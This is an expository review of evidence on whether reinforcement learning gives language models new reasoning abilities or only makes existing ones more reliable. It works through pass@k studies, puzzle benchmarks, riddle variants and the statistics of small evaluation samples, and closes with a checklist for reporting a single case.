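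| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 80% |
| 31 | 79.6% | 80% |
| 32 | 80.6% | 80% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 80% |

The trained model does far better on a single attempt, but its curve levels off at 80%, and the base model's curve overtakes it at 32 attempts. After training, the model solves no new problems and can no longer solve two that it could solve before.

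Pass@k curves show how many problems a model solves, but not how it solves them. Suppose the base model solves a counting problem 5% of the time by listing cases, and the trained model solves it 90% of the time with a formula it never used before. Training has then created a procedure, but the curve would look the same if the model had only become more reliable at listing cases.

### Curves that cross

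Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For mathematics, they compared several Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The problems ranged from grade-school word problems to the AIME, and the models had up to 1,024 attempts at each. The researchers also tested programming and problems with images, but the starting models for those tests had already learned to follow instructions.

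The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several stages on 821 hard problems that they had kept out of the training:

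| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss at 150 steps is under one point, or about seven problems. When the researchers compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms on the same problems, the scores at 256 attempts ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six scores were slightly above the base model's. These results suggest that training greatly improved the first attempt and, at least early on, barely changed the range of solvable problems. They don't support the claim that training always narrows that range.

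The lists of solved problems also support selection. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model missed, and missed four that the starting model solved.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model can already produce every reasoning path the trained model uses. They found that the base model assigns the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own most typical answers. But they measured this on only two AIME problems, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

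### Answers a model can guess

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model's answers, though not random, vary more than a trained model's, and this variety alone raises the chance that one of them is right by luck. A base model's lead when k, the number of attempts, is large is therefore weak evidence that it can solve more of the problems by reasoning.

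To account for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues had the base model answer the AIME problems without any working and removed those it occasionally got right that way, which left 18 of the 30. The curves for the remaining problems showed a similar pattern, as did those for programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

They also read traces by hand, choosing problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model solved 25 such word problems and wrote at least one sound trace for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 and wrote at least one sound trace for 23. On the filtered AIME problems, the base model wrote a sound trace for five of six problems, excluding a seventh that was ambiguous. The trained model did so for four of six.

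One of the AIME traces that the researchers print as correct contains two arithmetic mistakes. The problem describes 900 residents, each of whom owns between one and four kinds of item, and asks how many own all four. After two failed attempts, the base model wrote down the right equation. It then added up the items as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the number to subtract as 805 instead of 905. Both totals were 100 too low, so the mistakes cancelled and the model arrived at the right answer, 73. The trace is still evidence that the base model had a sound method, but it also shows that the hand check was lenient about arithmetic.

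The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by The Decoder, objects more broadly that the training used only two sets of fairly simple mathematics problems, which he calls "great for controlled ablations" but unsuitable for finding the limits of reinforcement learning. This is true of the study's main mathematics models, but not of its programming models. Yue replied that the study focused on reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, and that OpenAI's models probably have other training too. The run in the table was also much shorter than R1-Zero's, lasting 450 steps compared with 10,400 for the DeepSeek model.

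By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Many small "reasoning models" are trained this way, so their new abilities provide little evidence of what reinforcement learning can create.

### Longer and more varied training

ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, tested whether much longer training would extend the range of problems a model could solve. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on R1's traces, so it compares a reasoning model with a version of itself that was trained for longer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on the same series of models, describes a run of about 16,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. With one attempt per problem,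 scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles.

ProRL argued that such training can extend what a model can do, especially on tasks where it was initially weak. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) later tested this claim on individual questions in *The Invisible Leash?*, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. Four of these researchers had also worked on ProRL.

Their results include examples of both hypotheses. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, the trained model solved 96% of instances on the first attempt and the starting model 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On another version of the colouring puzzle, the trained model kept its lead however many attempts the researchers allowed. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, training raised the first-attempt score from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting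 model solved 40% and the trained model 30%.

Across 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never did, 39 of them outside mathematics. It failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may not solve it at all in another test. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the net loss is probably real.

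The comparison on the AIME is less informative because random guessing would find almost every answer in 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. Wu and colleagues also found that the ProRL model's final answers were much less varied, which could explain the gap even if the model had lost no reasoning ability.

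In a separate experiment, one Qwen model was trained in two ways on the same mathematics problems, once by imitating worked solutions and once by reinforcement learning. On the Minerva benchmark, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 40.8% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 36.0% for the model trained by imitation. Within 256 attempts, the imitation-trained model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the model trained by reinforcement learning 55.2%. Training the same base model on the same problems could therefore broaden the range of problems it solved, but this form of reinforcement learning did not.

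### From no successes to all of them

Wu and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. In that strict sense, a base model already has every procedure anyone could write down. It is more useful to ask whether the model produces a procedure often enough for training to find and reward it.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for problems where the answer is no. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

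The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family, even with 128 attempts at each. That makes 12,800 failures, so its success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, because there were no successes to reward.

The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for the share of test tapes that a factory sorted correctly. The programs improved for about 100 steps and then stopped improving, with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole test set.

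This is the clearest evidence here that training can create procedures. A factory has to sort all its test tapes correctly, so guessing cannot explain the result, and a method that did not appear in 12,800 attempts is new for practical purposes. Yet each stage of the training worked by selection. Partial credit favoured programs that were somewhat better than the rest, and building on those programs eventually made complete solutions common enough to reward. Repeated selection can therefore create a procedure, as long as the intermediate steps earn a reward.

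Such steps are not always available. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the same partial credit produced no complete solutions. When the researchers replaced partial credit with practice on other puzzles, practice on a related kind of pattern matching led to near-complete mastery, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training with a planned sequence of problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

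All the models in these tests are small by the standards of late 2026. An Anthropic model found a new algorithm for 3SUM, but this does not show whether reinforcement learning created the ability to find it. To find out, researchers would have to give the same task many times to the version of the model from before its reasoning training.

### Harder, combined and unfamiliar problems

A procedure that training creates or strengthens may still work only on problems like those in the training set. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems by some of the same researchers, distinguishes three ways a test problem can go beyond training. It can be a harder version of a familiar problem, combine skills that the model learned separately, or require a new strategy.

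Reinforcement learning on OMEGA's separate skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%. But models that had mastered two skills almost always failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Sun and colleagues applied the same three categories to programming. The model had to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. It trained on six basic kinds of simulation, one skill at a time:

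| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same kinds, same difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, moderately harder | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, much harder | under 10% |
| Two skills combined | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion | near 0% |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the combined problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in programming because the model can merge two pieces of code, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect the skills. That would also explain why, in the same experiment, the model still could not solve problems with new kinds of motion, such as a ball that repeats its path forever.

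A model's ability to combine skills may also depend on what it learned before reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a test with chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. When the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved its results on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper notes that an earlier study reached the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

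The result with the two-part examples looks like selection followed by generalisation to larger instances. It also gives a practical reason to train on combined tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that this also improves the individual skills, while training on the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

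### Steering a base model

Researchers can try to make the base model reason without retraining it, using a technique called steering. They add a vector to the model's internal activations while it generates text to push it towards a certain behaviour. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), adding such vectors made two models trained on R1's traces backtrack more, express more uncertainty and test more examples. Subtracting the vectors reduced these behaviours.

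*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses steering to build a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. The base model writes every token. The reasoning model's internal activity determines which kind of reasoning step should come next, and the hybrid adds the matching steering vector to the base model. To find these vectors, the researchers ran the reasoning model's traces through the base model, found where the two models predicted different tokens, and adjusted each vector to bring the base model's predictions closer to the reasoning model's.

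The argument is that if the hybrid performs nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have been able to carry out the steps, and training mainly taught it when to use them. This fits the earlier finding that QwQ's base model adapted to renamed blocks in almost the same way as QwQ.

However, the base model in the hybrid does not find the solution by itself, because the reasoning model determines when to apply the vectors, and the vectors come from the reasoning model's traces. A single vector is probably too small to contain a whole new procedure, which supports the claim that the base model can carry out the individual steps. But choosing and ordering the steps is a large part of many algorithms. Long multiplication, for example, requires knowing when to multiply, add and carry digits, as well as how to do each.

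### Training with and without traces

Reinforcement learning changes a model's answers and its reasoning traces together. To isolate the effect of the traces, researchers can train two copies of a model by imitation, one on answers with traces and one on answers alone.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, used one large Qwen3 model as the teacher and had it answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off. They then trained base models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other. The table shows results after training on 1.3 million general examples:

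| Model size | Open-ended mathematics, no traces | Open-ended mathematics, traces | General multiple choice, no traces | General multiple choice, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7% | 22.4% | 49.6% | 43.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1% | 43.7% | 65.2% | 65.0% |
| 3 billion | 39.9% | 55.4% | 72.0% | 75.6% |
| 7 billion | 45.0% | 66.3% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| 14 billion | 53.6% | 74.7% | 82.3% | 90.4% |

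Traces helped most on open-ended mathematics and helped the smallest models least. They also require more computation because they are 5 to 20 times longer than direct answers. On open-ended mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model trained without traces did about as well as the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with them, and took less computation to train.

The study also tested generalisation to new kinds of problem by training models on mathematics alone. The effect of mathematical traces on other subjects depended on the model's size. On general open-ended tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% without traces and 38.3% with them. The 14-billion-parameter model did nearly as well with traces as without on these tasks, and traces raised its score on general multiple-choice questions from 81.5% to 90.3%.

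Boizard and colleagues say that the two conditions differ only in the format of the answers, but a teacher with its reasoning mode on probably also gives more correct answers. Some of the benefit may therefore come from imitating better answers rather than from the traces themselves.

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) avoids this problem by using logic statements whose truth a program can establish. Its dataset contains more than 23 million statements, each with a proof that it is true or false. One group of models learned to write the proof and then the verdict, and the other learned to give the verdict immediately. Both groups were trained on statements with short proofs and tested on statements with longer ones, to measure generalisation to larger instances.

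The researchers divided the statements into four sets that differ in variety and in the number of proof steps:

| Set of statements | Variety | Proofs | Usually better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | highest | shorter | with traces |
| Only "if … then" | high | shorter | with traces |
| Conclusions built only with "or" | lowest | longer | without traces |
| Pigeonhole problems | low | longest | without traces |

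In a pigeonhole problem, the task is to decide whether a group of pigeons can fit into a set of holes without sharing. On these problems, the 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly beat the one with traces by up to 50 percentage points. Traces therefore helped models generalise to longer proofs when the statements were varied, but not when the statements were similar and needed very long proofs.

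The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, explains that long traces dilute the information a model needs for its answer. This explanation comes from a much simpler task, in which a one-layer transformer decides whether two symbols belong to the same chain. To handle chains twice as long, a network that answers directly has to be twice as wide, while one that writes a trace has to be four times as wide. In the logic experiment itself, the models with traces made fewer wrong judgements overall, but an important failure on long problems was that they often kept writing and never reached a verdict.

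The direct models must have achieved their higher scores without carrying out the proofs internally, because pigeonhole proofs can be exponentially long, far too long for a single forward pass. Perhaps they compared the numbers of pigeons and holes, or used a statistical pattern in the statements. Even a crude procedure can score well when there are only two possible verdicts. The models with traces had learned to imitate one fixed method of searching for proofs, including its dead ends. A model that develops its own traces through reinforcement learning might find a shorter argument, but Tong and colleagues did not test any such models.

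## What a comparison on one problem can establish

The logic experiment used millions of statements, but people arguing publicly about reasoning models often cite a single puzzle as evidence, and sometimes a single answer.

A single verified solution to a problem the model has not seen before shows that the model can solve that problem under those conditions. For example, one session was enough to show that an Anthropic model could find a faster algorithm for 3SUM. The answer must also be hard to reach by luck. The 255-move solution to the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi is too long to guess, but a random guess at parity is right half the time.

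A single failure shows only that the model failed that time. It may have made an isolated mistake, refused to answer, run out of tokens or been given a problem with no solution, like the largest River Crossing puzzles in the first version of the Apple study.

Repeated runs are needed to claim how often a model succeeds, and many instances are needed to make a claim about a kind of problem. To claim that the model uses a general procedure, it must succeed on instances where the rival procedures would give a different answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing one test does not establish that a model has a capacity, and failing it does not prove that the model lacks it. The 3SUM result is consistent with this, because a capacity covers more than one problem.

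### No successes in 25 runs

Suppose a model fails 25 independent runs in a row. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{25}$. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{25} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/25} \approx 0.113$$

The Apple researchers took 25 answers at each puzzle size. A model that succeeds 11% of the time would still fail all 25 about 5% of the time, so a single score of zero is compatible with a success rate of up to about 11%. Zeros at several neighbouring sizes are stronger evidence that the model rarely or never succeeds.

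The same reasoning works for successes. A model that succeeds in its only run could have a true rate as low as 5%.

| Runs | If all fail, the true rate could be as high as | If all succeed, it could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 25 | 11% | 89% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |

Many studies calculate error bars with a simpler formula, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$ for an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ runs. If all the runs fail or all succeed, the standard error is zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the formula is least reliable on small tests.

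They recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard correction for small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all success rates are equally likely. For 25 failures in 25 runs, the Bayesian upper bound is 10.9%, almost the same as the bound above. For one success in one run, the Bayesian lower bound is 22% instead of 5%, because with so little data the bound depends mostly on the starting assumption.

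Comparing two models takes more than one run of each. If both models succeed half the time and each is run once, one will succeed and the other fail in half of all comparisons. Three successes out of three against none out of three is better evidence. If the models are equally good and three of the six runs succeed, the chance that all three successes belong to the first model is 1 in 20.

All these figures assume independent runs. At temperature zero, where answers barely vary, 25 runs contain little more information than one.

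### Alice's brothers and sisters

Repeated runs also measure performance only on the instance tested. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that can be. In its riddle, Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister.

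"Alice in Wonderland" (Nezhurina et al., 2024) tests models on a riddle that says how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. GPT-4, a standard model, was given four versions with different numbers, 60 times each. It was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. With 60 runs per version, chance cannot explain such a difference. Testing only one of these versions would have given a precise estimate of GPT-4's accuracy on that version but a badly wrong estimate of its accuracy on the riddle in general.

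More runs on the same version would not have shown how often the model solves other versions. Suppose a model always solves half of all versions and never solves the rest. Sixty runs on one version would then give a score of either 0% or 100%, while one run on each of 60 versions would give a score near 50%, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

The choice of version also determines which procedures a test can rule out. This table compares the right procedure with two invented shortcuts:

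| Version, in the order stated | Sisters plus one (correct) | Last number plus one | Larger number plus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: three brothers, six sisters | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2: two sisters, four brothers | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3: four sisters, one brother | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 4: four brothers, one sister | 2 | 2 | 5 |

One correct answer to version 2 is better evidence against these shortcuts than 60 correct answers to version 1. GPT-4's results on versions 3 and 4 are what the last-number shortcut would produce, but they do not show that GPT-4 used it. Both the numbers and the order of brothers and sisters change between those versions, and either change could have affected the results.

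The reasoning model o1-preview scored below 60% on one version of a harder riddle about circles of colleagues and above 80% on another, although the versions differ in only one number.

To find out why models failed the riddle, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of Alice's family and asked easier questions, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the riddle. Models that failed the riddle mostly got these questions right, so they could read the text and do the arithmetic. The researchers conclude that the models do not recognise the structure that the versions share.

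The researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which may exaggerate the swings because a model that slightly favours the right answer will then give it almost every time. They report that other temperatures produced the same main pattern.

The standard models with the highest average scores across the four versions were GPT-4o (59%), Claude 3 Opus (51%) and GPT-4 (48%). Most of the others averaged well below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

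The researchers tested reasoning models on newer riddles, because the original had been public since May 2024. In one of them, friends replace the brothers and sisters. The table compares scores on that riddle with scores on the 2024 AIME:

| Reasoning model | AIME | Friends riddle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 59% |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's outputs | 70% | 54% |
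| o1-mini | 64% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's outputs | 56% | 11% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's outputs | 73% | 0.3% |

Across three of the newer riddles, o3-mini and o1-preview averaged more than 70%, while the largest standard models, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed well below 20%. V3 and R1 are a matched pair, so this is good evidence that training a model to reason raises its average on such riddles. However, R1's score still varied greatly from one version of a riddle to another.

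The last row shows that a model can solve most problems in a hard contest but almost none of the versions of an easy riddle. The study reports that all its models followed the requested answer format, which rules out formatting errors as the explanation. As the researchers acknowledge, the study is limited to one family of riddles, so its results reveal little about how often such gaps occur elsewhere.

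### Other explanations for a difference

When a reasoning model succeeds where a standard model fails, training to reason is only one possible cause. Researchers can test the others separately:

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| More computation | Compare the models at equal numbers of tokens as well as equal numbers of answers |
| Different training data | Use a matched pair, or train two copies of one model on data that differ only in the traces |
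| A newer model | Add a standard model released at about the same time as the reasoning model |
| Hidden instructions | Run both models through the developer interface with the same published instructions |
| Output format | Grade the answers again, accepting correct ones in the wrong format |
| Refusal | Count refusals separately, then reword whatever triggered them |
| An instance already seen | Generate new instances of the same size and difficulty |

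Several of these causes mattered in the earlier cases, including the model's age in contest programming, the output format in the grid puzzles Beger and colleagues used, and refusals on the renamed blocks.

A chat app usually adds hidden instructions to the user's question and may let the model run code, so two people who ask the same model may be testing different systems. In a comment on *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, an article by the scientist and author Gary Marcus, a reader reports that a chatbot solved the nine-disk Tower of Hanoi and made an animation of it. The chatbot may well have run a program. If so, its success does not conflict with a model's failure to list the moves without running code.

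### Famous and obscure olympiad problems

Researchers can test whether a model has already seen a problem by comparing its performance on famous problems and obscure ones of similar difficulty. Li, Luo and Pan did this with o1-mini soon after its release in *OpenAI-o1 AB Testing* (2024), using 60 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 60 from the training camp for China's national team. The training camp problems are harder to find online. They left out the proof problems and checked only the final answers to the rest.

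| Type of problem | Famous | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| Find all objects of some kind | 16 of 23 | 19 of 27 |
| Solve an equation or optimise | 3 of 14 | 5 of 23 |
| Total | 19 of 37 (51%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

They found no significant difference and concluded that o1-mini relied on reasoning rather than memory. The scores are close, but the samples are too small to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ranges from 18 points higher on the obscure problems to 25 points higher on the famous ones.

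Their test statistic also leaves out the sample size, so even scores of 90% and 10% would not have differed significantly. Equal scores would be evidence only against memorisation. On one problem, o1-mini found all the solutions by trying values but did not prove that there were no others.

This comparison is now of historical interest. Unsolved problems are a better test, because a model's training data cannot contain a solution to them.

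### Whether reasoning is all or nothing

Even after ruling out these other causes, people disagree about what a failure means. Marcus takes the Apple results as strong evidence against general reasoning in language models. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. On this view, a model that fails at eight disks has not learned the general method, even though programs for the puzzle are freely available online, and its success with four disks can mislead people into thinking that it has. Marcus also quotes Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple researchers, who concludes from the models' traces that their process is "not logical and intelligent".

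Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight disks, but replies that this is why people invented computers. He thinks an artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine.

Lawrence Chan, who reran the Hanoi test, thinks the useful question is how well a model's heuristics carry over to the problems people care about. He rejects the assumption that a system either reasons or merely matches patterns, because any agent with limited computation relies on heuristics that have worked before. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and Chan admits he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 Hanoi moves without an error. Learning can start with memorised cases, move on to shallow heuristics and end with heuristics that work widely.

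Chan also points to earlier claims about fundamental limits. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer network cannot compute XOR, the parity problem for two digits. But networks with more layers can compute it.

Marcus has the stronger argument on reliability, because conventional software solves the Tower of Hanoi every time and the models of 2025 did not. The inference from this unreliability to a lack of general reasoning is much weaker, since occasional errors alone could explain the collapse in accuracy. The 3SUM algorithm also counts against a strict version of the claim about training data, though a defender could reply that the algorithm's components were already published.

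Chan's position is harder to test because, if every useful heuristic counts as some degree of reasoning, hardly any failure would be evidence against it. It becomes testable once someone states in advance which new problems a heuristic should handle and how often it should succeed.

### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Psychologists face the same problem with infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes how babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface. They evidently expect things to fall, but their poor hand control keeps them from showing it when they handle toys.

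Removing an obstacle can also help show that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

Firestone recommends giving people and machines the same constraints or adapting the task to each. In one case, an image classifier labelled a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle. People would not normally describe it that way, but when they had to choose from the classifier's labels, they agreed with it more often than they would have by chance.

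A difference that remains in a fair comparison is more likely to be deep, but its cause can still be uncertain. In Firestone's example, a group of image networks could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. The researchers who tested them blamed the networks' design, in which information flows only forwards, without feedback. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks.

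In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) apply the distinction to language models and describe two mistakes: assuming that a failure always means the ability is missing, and dismissing a successful method because people do not use it. Rejecting Claude's two-path addition because schools teach another method would be the second mistake, but failure on long numbers would be a valid reason to reject it.

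One obstacle they discuss is a lack of computation. An experimental model refines its answer through repeated internal steps instead of writing a trace. Its task was to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. After a few steps the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Another obstacle is interference. In small networks trained on a form of addition, memorised answers can keep lowering the test score after the network has formed a general method.

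It is often unclear what counts as an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and must change another string the same way. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a shuffled one. Critics inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions, which the models did badly.

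The answer depends on whether counting is part of the ability being tested. Similarly, the long list of moves in Tower of Hanoi is an obstacle when the test is of planning, but producing it is part of the task when the test is of execution.

A model that fails at first but succeeds with more computation does not necessarily have the ability being tested, since even random guessing finds AIME answers with enough attempts. A claim that a model has an ability therefore needs to state how much computation and help the model may use.

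### A checklist for reporting a case

A report of a single case is much more useful if it gives:

- the full prompt, including any system instructions, worked examples and tools
- the exact model version, the date, the effort setting, the temperature and the token limit
- the number of instances and runs, with the successes for each instance listed separately
- an interval for each success rate that remains valid when every run fails or every run succeeds
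- the tokens each model used
- the method of checking answers, and proof that the instance has a solution
- separate counts of wrong answers, refusals, cut-off answers and answers in the wrong format
- whether the instance or its solution was public before the model's training ended
- the rival procedures considered, with an instance on which each would fail
- the complete outputs, including the failures
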